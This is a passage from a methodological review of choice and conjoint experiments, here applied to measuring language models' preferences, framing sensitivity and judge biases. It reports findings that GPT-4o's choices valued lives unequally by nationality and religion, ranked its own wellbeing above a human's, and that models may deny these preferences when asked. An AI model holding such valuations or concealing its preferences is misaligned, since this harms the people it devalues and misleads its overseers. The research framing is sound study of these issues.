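Imai (2020), in *Discussion: Conjoint Controversy*, says that the choice of profiles does not affect the AMCE if there are no interactions. This holds exactly only if attributes don't interact in their effects on the probability of being chosen, and the logistic curve causes such interactions even when utilities are additive. In the invented example, reaching 10,000 people instead of 1,000 raises the probability from 50% to 69% against a rival that reaches 1,000 and is otherwise identical. If the rival still reaches 1,000 but is better on the other three attributes, the probability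 rises only from 11% to 21%. A study with many one-sided comparisons will therefore report smaller AMCEs.

Hainmueller and colleagues recommended weighting all profiles equally unless there was a strong reason not to. Most researchers do this, according to *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022). In an earlier talk, *Conjoint Analysis with Population Data* (2019), the same researchers said that over 90% of papers did so. They proposed a population AMCE, which weights profiles by how common they are in reality. For example, a study of election candidates could take these weights from actual politicians.

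Hypothetical outcomes have no such population, so it is hard to say what mix would be realistic. For a small design, however, the researcher can have the model compare all 120 pairs and then calculate the AMCE with several sets of weights. If the AMCE of consent changes greatly from one set to another, the researcher should report the range or separate effects for surgery and cash.

### The dispute over what the AMCE means

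In surveys of people, the AMCE also averages over respondents. In *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) object that political scientists often treat this average as the majority's preference, although the two can point in opposite directions.

Imai reproduces their example of five voters and four candidates, a man and a woman from each of two parties. Three voters rank the Republican man first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Democratic woman. The other two rank the Democratic woman first, then the Republican woman, the Democratic man and the Republican man. When both candidates belong to the same party, three of the five voters prefer the man. Yet the AMCE of being male is −1/15, a disadvantage of nearly seven percentage points.

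This happens because the AMCE reflects how strongly each voter feels as well as whom they prefer. The three voters care more about party than gender, so they rank men only one place above women on average. The other two rank both women above both men, an average difference of two places. Added together, the differences come to four places in favor of women and three in favor of men.

Bansak and colleagues accept this but consider it an advantage. Real candidates nearly always differ in several ways at once, so the strength of a preference determines whether it affects anyone's vote. In their example, most people are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if everything else were equal, but hardly anyone would vote on that basis. The AMCE of being right-handed would be close to zero, which correctly predicts its effect on vote share. Vote shares or individual votes were a main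 outcome in 87% of the 82 articles on voting they reviewed.

According to Imai, the two sides agree about what the AMCE is and disagree only about when it is useful. Acharya and colleagues show how much it can conceal about individual preferences. They reanalysed a study in which 1,191 people chose between candidates, and used a neural network to estimate each respondent's part-worths from characteristics such as the respondent's party, age and education. The average effects of gender and empathy were both close to zero, but the estimates implied that 83% of respondents preferred women, whereas respondents were almost evenly split on empathy, with 49% liking empathetic candidates.

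The 83% figure includes even the slightest leaning, so it supports the critics less than it seems to. In the same study, gender accounted for only about 3% of the variation in utility, while the candidates' policy plans accounted for 66%. Gender was therefore rather like handedness in the defenders' example. Empathy provides a better argument against relying on the AMCE, because its average hides a real disagreement between Democrats and Republicans.

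Much of the dispute seems not to apply to a single language model, because it has no electorate. Bansak and colleagues argue that ordinary conjoint data can't show what fraction of voters prefer an attribute, because each person answers too few questions. But a researcher can ask a language model about all eight pairs of programmes that differ only in consent. If it prefers consent in all eight, the direction of its preference is clear, and the AMCE shows how much consent affects its choices when the programmes also differ in other ways.

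The problem returns if Chawla and colleagues are right that a model may draw one of several orderings for each answer. A model that followed the first ordering in the voting example 60% of the time and the second 40% of the time would behave like the five voters. Given a man and a woman from the same party, it would usually choose the man, but its AMCE would favour women.

### Correcting for response error

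People often give a different answer when they see the same comparison again. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, repeated eight published studies with new respondents. After five comparisons, they showed each person the first one again with the two options' positions swapped. People chose the same option only 77% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. None of the 9,472 people in their surveys reported noticing the repetition.

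The correction assumes that everyone has a definite preference and reports the opposite with probability τ. Two answers then agree if both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

$$(1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2 = 1 - 2\tau(1-\tau)$$

An agreement of 77% implies that τ is about 0.13. Because wrong answers partly cancel right ones, the observed AMCE is only 1 − 2τ times the true one, or about 73% of it. The researcher therefore divides the observed AMCE by this factor, so 12 points becomes about 16. All AMCEs grow in the same proportion, so their ratios don't change. But differences between groups of respondents can even change sign if some groups make more errors than others.

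It matters here that the error rate does not depend on the options. Clayton and colleagues found that people repeated their own choices about equally often however complex the profiles were and however much they differed, except in very artificial cases.

This finding is hard to reconcile with the random utility model, in which people should change their minds more often about options that are nearly equal. With the invented part-worths, the judge chooses programme A 43% of the time and B 57% of the time. Under that model, this is a slight preference for B. But if the researcher estimated τ from this pair alone, it would be 0.43, and after the correction the researcher would conclude that the judge always prefers B and was wrong in 43% of its answers. The correction would remove the information about how close the two programmes are.

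A researcher should therefore check how a language model's repeated answers vary before correcting them. If they vary most when two programmes have similar utilities, the variation helps measure the strength of the preference and should stay in the data. A correction makes more sense if the model gives odd answers at about the same rate for close and one-sided comparisons.

### When the respondent is one model

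A language model chooses its answer in much the same way as the logit formula describes. Before it produces each token, or small unit of text, it calculates a score for every token it could use. A rule called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If the answer must be A or B and their scores are *z*(A) and *z*(B), the relative probability of A is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z(A)-z(B))/T}}$$

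The temperature *T* controls how random the choice is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this rule is exactly a random utility model with the scores as utilities. In a survey of people the utilities are hidden, but anyone can read the scores of a model whose weights are public. For other models, researchers must estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times. The result applies to single-token answers. If the model reasons in writing first, its final scores also depend on that reasoning, which may vary between runs.

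With a score difference of −0.3, the model has a 43% probability of choosing A at a temperature of 1, but 35% at a temperature of 0.5. At a temperature close to zero, it always chooses B. The choice probabilities change even though the scores stay the same, so a researcher comparing two models' part-worths needs to know the temperature of both.

Surveying 1,000 people shows how much their preferences differ, but asking one model the same question 1,000 times only gives a better estimate of a probability that the model's scores already determine. The estimate of 43% has a standard error of about 5 points with 100 answers and about half a point with 10,000. The additional answers don't show how another model would answer, or how the same model would respond to a different template.

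Survey researchers face a milder version of this problem when each person answers several questions. In a study with about 13 choices per person, Acharya and colleagues found that accounting for the similarity among each person's answers made the standard errors 3.72 times larger. This adjustment is impossible with only one respondent, but the researcher can estimate the part-worths separately for several templates, attribute orders or models and report how much they vary.

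Some of the AMCE's requirements are easier to meet with a model than with people. Earlier comparisons cannot affect later ones if each is made in a new conversation, and the researcher still controls which levels appear. But the position of the options may well matter, since Buchanan and Foster found that moving an option within a menu could change the value a model attached to it.

Each pair has to appear in both orders. Suppose that programme A's utility is 0.3 lower than B's, and that coming first adds 1 to an option's utility. The judge then chooses A about 67% of the time when A comes first and 21% when it comes second. If A always came first, the answers would suggest that the judge prefers A, however many were collected.

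The average of the two percentages is 44%, which is close to the 43% without position bias. With a bonus of 3, however, the percentages would be 94% and 4%, and their average of 49% would make the judge look almost indifferent, although its preference for B had not changed. Adding position to the model as another part-worth is better because it estimates the bias separately. Position bias can also make the correction for response error fail. A judge that always chose the first option would never choose the same programme again after the researcher swapped the sides, but no value of τ can produce an agreement below 50%.

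## What structured choice experiments have found in language models

When researchers ask language models to choose between pairs of world events, human lives or hotel rooms, a utility model often fits the answers well. The fitted utilities are harder to interpret, because they depend on whose preferences the prompt asks about and how the researcher puts the question, and they may have little influence on what the language model does outside the experiment.

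### Consistent choices and unequal lives

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models of very different sizes to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 short descriptions, usually asking each question ten times. They checked consistency by sampling triples of outcomes and looking for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model choosing at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle was below 1%. The Thurstone model also predicted larger models' choices better, and larger models' utilities were more similar to one another.

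A low rate of preference cycles is weaker evidence of finely graded values when the outcomes differ enormously, because a model without such values could still consistently rank a fall in global poverty above a kayak, and a kayak above an asteroid strike. Calculating exchange rates is a more demanding use of the same method, because the rates depend on how far apart the outcomes are in value as well as on their order.

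To estimate them, Mazeika and colleagues used their "N units of X" outcomes, such as numbers of lives in a particular country. For each good *X* they fitted the curve

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$$

and dropped any good whose curve fitted poorly. Two quantities are worth the same when their utilities are equal, so *N* units of *X* are worth *M* units of *Y* when

$$M = \exp\left(\frac{a_X \ln N + b_X - b_Y}{a_Y}\right)$$

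GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, made choices under this method that implied roughly 10 American lives were worth one Japanese life, and roughly 10 Christian lives were worth one atheist's. Its choices also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

An exchange rate of 10 to 1 can come from a moderate preference. Suppose, for illustration, that both curves have a slope of 0.5 and lie 1.15 apart. The exchange rate is then e^(1.15/0.5), or about 10. Yet with equal numbers of lives on each side, Thurstone's formula with both variances set to 1 predicts that the model would pick the favoured country only 79% of the time. The exchange rate is large because the curves are flat. If a model distinguishes only weakly between 100 lives and 1,000, it takes a large difference in numbers to offset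 a moderate preference about anything else. With a slope of 2, the same gap between the curves would give an exchange rate of about 1.8.

An exchange rate reflects both a preference between goods and some insensitivity to numbers. The unequal valuation of lives is troubling either way, but the insensitivity is a separate failing, and we can't tell from the ratio alone how much it contributes.

### Rewording, translating and relabelling the question

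Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini depended on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions and outcomes into six other languages. In other versions, they changed capitalisation, punctuation and spacing, or added typing errors. They asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and replaced the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after long stretches of computer code and bug reports.

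The correlation between the two sets of utilities for each pair of versions was described as high in all five tests. Changing the temperature also made little difference, with correlations above 0.99, but the number of answers per question mattered more.

These tests show that the ranking does not depend on one exact form of the question. They provide less evidence about the effect of how outcomes are worded, because each version changes the question or alters every outcome in the same way. None rewrites one outcome in warmer prose while leaving the competing outcome plain. Even translation may preserve such a difference, since a good translator tries to keep the tone of the original.

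A high correlation can also hide changes that matter. Suppose the outcomes' values follow a bell curve, and each wording adds a random shift a quarter as large as their typical spread. Two versions of the list would still correlate at about 0.94, but a shift of that size would move an outcome in the middle of the ranking by about 50 places out of 500. It could also double an exchange rate, because with the invented slope of 0.5, a shift of 0.35 in one good's utilities is enough.

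The order of the options had a clearer effect. When GPT-4o had no strong preference within a pair, it tended to answer A in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how the models express indifference when the prompt forces a choice. In support, they show that utilities predict new choices much better when answers are averaged over both orders.

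A model that answers A only when it is indifferent would show the same pattern as a model with an ordinary position bias, since position bias matters most in close comparisons. But a strong position bias could also hide a slight preference, whereas in the first model there is no preference to find when it answers A out of indifference.

### How well a model predicts which lives people prefer

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave the same choices to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, whereas the experiments above had no human respondents. Each choice was between two life stories of three to five paragraphs, covering work, family, friendships, hobbies and death. A research assistant had written 28 template stories by early November 2022, before language models were widely available.

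The stories are slotted narratives like the one for the aid programme, and the researchers randomised five attributes:

| Attribute | How it varied |
|---|---|
| Age at death | 60 to 90 |
| Household income | from two-thirds to four-thirds of a typical figure for the occupation |
| Year of death | 2000 to 2019, which together with age at death fixed the year of birth |
| Hardship at work | in a quarter of scenarios, one story had a sentence about stress, irregular hours or setbacks |
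| Good health | in a quarter of scenarios, one story had a sentence saying that the person was healthy before any final illness |

Both people in a pair were of the same sex, and their typical incomes differed by no more than a factor of five. These constraints gave 21,270 distinct scenarios. The main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, who chose which life they would prefer for themselves. GPT-5.4 received the same scenarios one at a time. In one version it had to answer immediately with a single letter, and in another it could reason first. The human results were not yet public, so the model could not have learned them from its training data.

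Two people who saw the same scenario agreed 61% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.22. GPT-5.4's answer predicted a randomly chosen person's choice better than another person's answer did. Its correlation with that person was 0.33 when it answered immediately and 0.36 when it reasoned, equivalent to about 66% and 68% agreement.

Part of the reason is that people's answers are noisy. When people saw the same scenario again about four weeks later, their two answers correlated at 0.49, compared with 0.83 and 0.88 for the model's repeated answers. Abdel Haq and colleagues assume that a respondent answers at random with probability ρ and otherwise follows a true preference. Two answers by the same person then correlate at (1 − ρ)², so a correlation of 0.49 puts ρ at 0.30. A random answer matches the true preference half the time, so about 15% of people's answers go against their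 true preference. This is close to the 13% implied by Clayton and colleagues' repeated questions.

After allowing for noise, Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that in an average scenario 80% of people prefer one life and 20% the other. Even a model that always tried to choose the majority's favourite could therefore reach a correlation of only 0.38 or 0.39 with a random person. GPT-5.4 came fairly close. It correctly inferred the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of scenarios when answering immediately and 92% when reasoning. The standard errors are about 12 percentage points, so both estimates are consistent with a perfect record.

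Predicting a choice is easier than reproducing the trade-offs behind it. The researchers measured these trade-offs by dividing the effect of each attribute by the effect of income. By their estimates, when GPT-5.4 answered immediately, it gave longevity about 45% more weight than people did and hardship at work about 31% less. When it reasoned first, it gave longevity about 127% more weight than people did and hardship about 75% more.

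Of the four valuations, only the reasoned valuation of longevity differs significantly from the human figure. The other three are too uncertain to establish close agreement. People's valuations of good health and year of birth were too imprecise for a useful comparison.

Reasoning improved the predictions but worsened the valuations. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that this is because reasoning directs the model to the most conspicuous features of a story. These features may often decide which life people choose, while how people weigh income against longevity may depend more on intuition.

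The researchers also estimated the value of each template's fixed text, holding the randomised attributes constant. A value of 0.5 means the story is worth as much as about 65% more income in an average story. People and the model largely agreed about which stories were better. Differences in people's valuations accounted for 84% of the variation in the model's valuations when it answered immediately and 58% when it reasoned. The slopes were 1.00 and 1.28 respectively, and neither differed significantly from 1.

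However, each template has only one fixed text, so the value given to it depends on how the story is told as well as on the life it describes. People and the model may both favour a charmingly told story. Agreement about the 28 stories is therefore good evidence that the model responds to these texts much as people do, but somewhat weaker evidence that it values the same things in a life.

### Whose preferences the answers describe

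Abdel Haq and colleagues wanted to learn about people, so they prompted GPT-5.4 to answer as a person would. Answers that put a high value on longevity are therefore predictions that Americans value it. Those predictions could be perfectly accurate even if the model had no preference about longevity.

Mazeika and colleagues use an almost identical question in their main experiments, but for a different purpose. They ask the model which state of the world "you" would prefer, without giving it a person to imitate. In a separate test, they put "You are Joe Biden" or the same sentence with another politician's name before the question. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. The outcomes and answer format stayed the same, so adding one sentence was enough to change whose preferences the model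 reported.

Leaving that sentence out does not guarantee that the model reports its own preferences. A computer program has no obvious use for a kayak, so a model that has to choose one may give the answer a typical person would. This explanation works less well for GPT-4o's high valuation of its own wellbeing, since few people would value a chatbot's wellbeing above a human's. But the model might have been playing an AI character from fiction.

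A prompt can also ask the model to choose for somebody else. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (Reusens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), the model acts as an assistant to a user who relies on it for every decision. The prompt for the basic experiment gives no information about the user, so the model has to assume what a hotel guest would want.

### Willingness to pay for a hotel room

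Reusens and colleagues described hotel rooms in Hong Kong by seven attributes, including price. The possible values of these attributes combine to make 480 different rooms, which they paired at random into 240 choices. They fitted a logit model to each language model's answers and divided the effect of each other attribute by the effect of price. The result is willingness to pay, an exchange rate between the attribute and money.

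The table gives these values in Hong Kong dollars, averaged over the two orders in which the models received the options. The last column has estimates from Masiero and colleagues' 2015 survey of hotel guests.

| Attribute | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hotel guests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view instead of city view | 352 | 240 | 252 | 771 |
| Each higher floor | 18 | 7 | 11 | 22 |
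| Access to the hotel club | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 | 437 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 421 | 258 | 161 | 226 |
| Free smartphone | 1,273 | 378 | 159 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 1,425 | 730 | 421 | 122 |

All three models valued the club and a refundable booking much more than the guests did, and the view much less. Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only as a scale, because there is no correct price for a view. The smaller models' results were not worth including in the table. Llama 3.2 3B always chose whichever room came first, and some small models appeared to prefer higher prices.

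The largest amounts should be interpreted cautiously. Prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200, so no choice could offer a saving of more than HK$1,600. Llama's figure of HK$1,701 for the club exceeds that limit, so the exact amount comes from extending the fitted curve. The figure does mean that the club nearly always outweighed the price.

The problem became much worse when the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and the company would pay for everything. Gemini's estimated willingness to pay for the club rose to HK$92,562 a night, because price had almost no effect on its choices and the estimate is calculated by dividing by that effect. When the user was instead a student travelling as cheaply as possible, Gemini chose the cheaper room every time. The researchers could not estimate any trade-off, because price explained every answer.

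The club's high value also depended on its description. The prompt mentioned breakfast and evening cocktails in a panoramic restaurant, while most other attributes got only a few words. When Reusens and colleagues shortened the club's description to a statement about access, willingness to pay for it fell to about half in all three models. When they lengthened the description of the harbour view to mention sunsets and the beautiful boats of famous people, its value almost doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two models.

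Reusens and colleagues warn that hotels could exploit this by writing more attractive descriptions. The danger is real, but their test changes facts as well as wording. A club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that may not, and someone who likes boats has a reason to pay to see them. The study's paraphrases are a better test of wording. Gemini's values stayed fairly stable across them, GPT-4o's varied more, and Llama's varied so much that some estimates for the view, the club and the smartphone were negative.

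Choices about money can also measure patience. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or a different amount after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and found the delayed amount that each model valued the same as the immediate $1,000. GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve, in which value falls quickly at first and then more slowly, as it often does for people. Reusens and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Goli and Singh, which found language models less patient than humans.

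### Whether different questions give the same utilities

All of these estimates come from choices between two options. If a model has stable values, a researcher should also be able to recover them with another kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this with flights, apartments and hotel rooms in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They described a user's preferences to the model and asked it to state amounts of money on that user's behalf.

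In one question, models estimated the most a user would pay for an item. In another, they estimated how much the price of one of two items would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. Suppose a model estimates that a user would pay up to $300 for a hotel room with a city view and $420 for one with a sea view, and the hotel charges $200 and $250. The city view then leaves the user $100 better off and the sea view $170 better off, so the price of the sea view could rise by $70 before the user became indifferent. If the model's direct estimate of that rise is $20, its three estimates are inconsistent.

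Ford and colleagues put 300 such questions to each of six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and asked each question 15 times. They then looked for the set of values that best reproduced the average answers. Each item could have any value, and the only restriction was that a dollar of price always cancelled a dollar of value. They divided the questions into nine groups by type of item and description of the user. For five models, no set of values fitted any of the groups to within the margin of error. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, they found clear misfits in four groups.

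The typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels. The larger error does not necessarily mean that models are worse at evaluating hotels, because the hotel questions covered only three rooms at different prices, which left fewer values to adjust.

The two kinds of question produced significantly different results in 42% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. These differences seldom changed which offer came out ahead. The two kinds of question produced clear preferences for opposite offers in only one to six of each model's 48 comparisons.

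Part of the disagreement may come from assuming that price simply subtracts from value. A user on a tight budget might find an extra $100 more painful at a high price than at a low one. A model could also take a higher price as a sign of a better room, and the question about a single item gives no price. Ford and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, so their results don't show whether models are less consistent than the people they advise.

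The findings are compatible with the low rate of cycles that Mazeika and colleagues report, because a model can order outcomes consistently when the question stays the same and still give different amounts when the question changes. The order of clearly different outcomes is therefore more trustworthy than the distances between them, which exchange rates and willingness to pay depend on.

### Whether utilities predict other behaviour

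Researchers could also ask a model to describe its own values instead of inferring them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, compared such descriptions with the preferences implied by medical decisions. For each patient, they asked a model for the probability of an illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The probability is needed because a cautious doctor and one who overestimates the risk may make the same diagnosis. If missing an illness is four times as bad as a false alarm, and deferring isn't an option, a doctor should diagnose it whenever its probability is above 20%.

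The models' decisions were fairly consistent with a fixed set of costs. But all four models had trouble stating the costs that best explained their decisions, and trouble adopting different costs when the prompt specified them. This is a reason to infer a model's preferences from its choices rather than from what it says about itself.

When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Naming a painting is still a choice, even without options labeled A and B, so this is only limited evidence that those preferences influence anything besides choices.

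*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* reports a test of effort. The researchers first fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes involving saving people of different religions or nationalities, saving animals, or adopting political policies. The utilities predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944, and never below 0.889.

The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version of the prompt, this outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking, and in the other it came from the bottom third. A panel of three language models compared the two pieces of work without being told which outcome each prompt had included.

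The preferred outcome's version won 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%), but it should have won clearly more than half if a preferred outcome motivated better work. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage, and larger differences in utility did not raise the win rate. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference either.

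The models could write better than they ordinarily did. When the prompt stressed the importance of the competition and of doing well, the panel preferred the work to the ordinary version 76.8% of the time. When the prompt called the model "world-class" rather than "skilled", the win rate was 61.2%.

The result does not prove that the models have no preferences, because a good professional might write equally well for a favourite charity and a less favoured one. The models may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fictional. But the consequences described in the prompt did have some effect. When the sponsor offered to fund something harmful, the models' work was worse, winning only 40.5% of the time against work for a competition with no sponsor. The researchers chose harmful causes that training had probably taught the models to avoid, rather than taking them from the fitted rankings.

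The paper also cites a study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Fitted utilities may therefore be a reasonable guide to what a model will recommend but a poor one to how hard it will work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

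## How much wording effect a fixed format removes

How much a fixed format helps depends on how large wording effects would be without it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models ranked outcomes similarly when the question changed, but they did not test rewording only one outcome in a pair. Other researchers have come closer to this, using answers to questions, moral dilemmas and risky choices.

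### The same content in another style

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five language-model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could call a tie. Soumik measured style bias as the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so an unbiased judge would score 0 and a judge that always chose markdown would score 1.

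Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68, Llama 3.3 70B 0.40 and GPT-4o 0.10. Without ties, a score of 0.76 would mean the model chose markdown 88% of the time.

Markdown might be easier to read. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each judged 30 of the pairs, and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This suggests that most of the judges choose markdown more often than people do. But there were only two human readers, one of them the author, and they agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, so their choices can't establish what people in general prefer.

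These were answers to questions, and layout is arguably part of an answer's quality because people have to read it. The bias also varied by topic, from 0.40 to 1.00 for factual questions and from −0.45 to 0.40 for creative writing, which is perhaps more like a description of an outcome. The 0.76 figure is therefore a poor guide to how judges would treat outcomes. Still, describing one programme in a bulleted list and its rival in a paragraph would be a mistake, and a fixed format prevents this.

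Length had no consistent effect. Soumik also paired answers with expanded versions that averaged nearly three times the length and were meant to add no new facts. Llama and both Gemini models favoured the longer answers, GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude slightly favoured the shorter ones, so no single correction for length would suit all five judges.

Ji and colleagues measured judges' sensitivity to both substance and style, using 600 research ideas in 15 versions each. Restyling an idea changed its score by an average of 0.566 points compared with a neutral paraphrase. Because this figure averages absolute changes, random variation in the scores also adds to it. When the weaker version of an idea lacked supporting detail or contained a logical flaw, the judges scored the better version higher only 50.4% of the time.

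When Ji and colleagues added a module that identified the text's style for the judge, the average change fell only to 0.501, but the judge recognised the better version 75.9% of the time. Sensitivity to style and failure to recognise the better version are evidently somewhat separate problems. A fixed format stops style from varying between outcomes, but the judge may still miss a difference in the facts.

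### Events told in different ways

Stories about real events are closer to outcome descriptions. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model rewrote each dilemma without changing the conflict. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B then decided who was at fault.

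Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is about what chance would produce, since the models were inconsistent on 8.3% of dilemmas when they judged the same text three times. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Third-person versions altered the most, at 27.3%, but a new first-person version without the forum's jargon still altered 21.3%. Retelling tended to shift blame from one party to everyone or no one.

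Some of the effect of point of view may be reasonable. People who ask whether they were in the wrong have an interest in the answer, so a reader may discount their account. A third-person version removes that reason for doubt. Descriptions of outcomes rarely have a narrator with a stake in the judgment, so point of view may matter less for them, and a template can use the third person throughout.

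Changes to the procedure had a similar effect. On 100 unaltered dilemmas, asking for an explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts. Moving the instructions to the system message, a separate text that sets the rules for a conversation, changed 22.5%. A fixed format for outcomes does not remove this effect, because it doesn't cover the question or the form of the answer. Two studies with identical descriptions could still get different results if they asked for verdicts in different ways.

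*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of rewriting with a plain paraphrase, using two-option choices in moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between personal obligations. Some rewrites made the scenario appeal to a particular value. Others stressed one option's short-term consequences and the other's long-term consequences, or made one option more vivid, so that "censor the post" became "hit censor, stopping it from spreading". The table shows the percentage of decisions that changed, with the figure for a plain paraphrase in brackets.

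| Model | Appeal to a value | Short or long term | Vivid wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.9 (18.0) | 30.2 (23.3) | 17.4 (18.5) |
| Mistral 7B | 36.3 (21.4) | 23.0 (15.9) | 8.6 (11.3) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.2 (21.5) | 37.9 (19.8) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Appealing to a value changed about twice as many decisions as a paraphrase did. However, the rewording sometimes changed the facts too. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which omits that the post is harmful.

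Vivid wording changed no more decisions than a paraphrase, which is mildly reassuring about the promotional description of the aid programme. But for Llama, vivid wording changed 9.2% of all decisions with a large shift in the probabilities of its answers, compared with 1.0% for paraphrases. It is also worrying that paraphrases changed between 11% and 23% of decisions, because they were not meant to influence the judge. These are small models, though Hwang and colleagues report similar patterns in larger ones.

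### Two wordings of a survival vote

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much larger effect in 82 models from 11 families, including Claude, GPT, Gemini, Llama and Qwen. They asked each model to imagine that every living person must choose A or B. Anyone who chooses A survives, and anyone who chooses B dies if fewer than half choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers when the prompt described what would happen to "you", and in 68.8% when it described what would happen to everyone. That share rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

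The prompts imply nearly the same rules but state different parts of them. Only the collective version states that everyone will survive if most people choose B, and only the individual version states that choosing A guarantees survival. Some of the difference may therefore come from which facts were easiest to find.

Wang and Zhang made a table of who survives under each combination of personal choice and overall result to show that their prompts were equivalent. Such a table would make a good canonical format, but they did not give it to the models. Their task also differs from choosing between two outcomes fully described in the prompt, because the models had to choose an action whose result depends on other people.

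### Lives saved and lives lost

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) used material closer to outcome descriptions. In one scenario, an outbreak threatens 600 people. A safe programme will save 200 for certain, while a risky one has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. In the loss version, the safe programme means that "400 people will die for certain". The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made this type of problem famous in 1981 by showing that people tend to choose the safe option when they read about gains and gamble when they read about losses.

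The other scenarios involved a reserve fund, municipal equipment and a forest, and each also had a gain version and a loss version. The table shows how often each model chose the safe option. Its last column comes from runs in which the models could read more about the options before choosing.

| Model | Safe choices, gain wording | Safe choices, loss wording | Gap in points | Gap with up to four information cards |
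|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 66 |

Even the smallest gap without cards was 27 points. The gap without cards also changed with the exact wording, varying by 7 to 50 points across the original and two paraphrases, depending on the model.

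All six models answered without reasoning first. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik tested 20 models and found that conversational models were sensitive to gain and loss wording but reasoning models were not. They suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference. This is plausible because subtraction shows that saving 200 of 600 people means losing 400.

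Reasoning may help less when the question requires no calculation. The four reasoning models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested still changed 19.4% of their verdicts under different procedures. In an exploratory comparison by Wang and Zhang, the collective wording raised the share of B answers from 0.3% to 25.4% when models showed their reasoning, and from 5.4% to 81.1% when they did not.

### Constant, randomised and averaged wording

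A researcher can hold the wording constant, randomise it or average over several versions. To compare these approaches, it helps to split the effect of wording into two parts:

$$\theta_{is} = v_i + w_s + d_{is}$$

Here *v*ᵢ is the value the judge gives to the facts of outcome *i*, *w*ₛ is the amount style *s* adds to every outcome, and *d*ᵢₛ is the additional amount the style adds to outcome *i* in particular. For example, promotional prose might make every programme sound better, with a larger effect for surgery than for cash.

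Holding the style constant removes *w*ₛ from every comparison but leaves the differences in *d*ᵢₛ.

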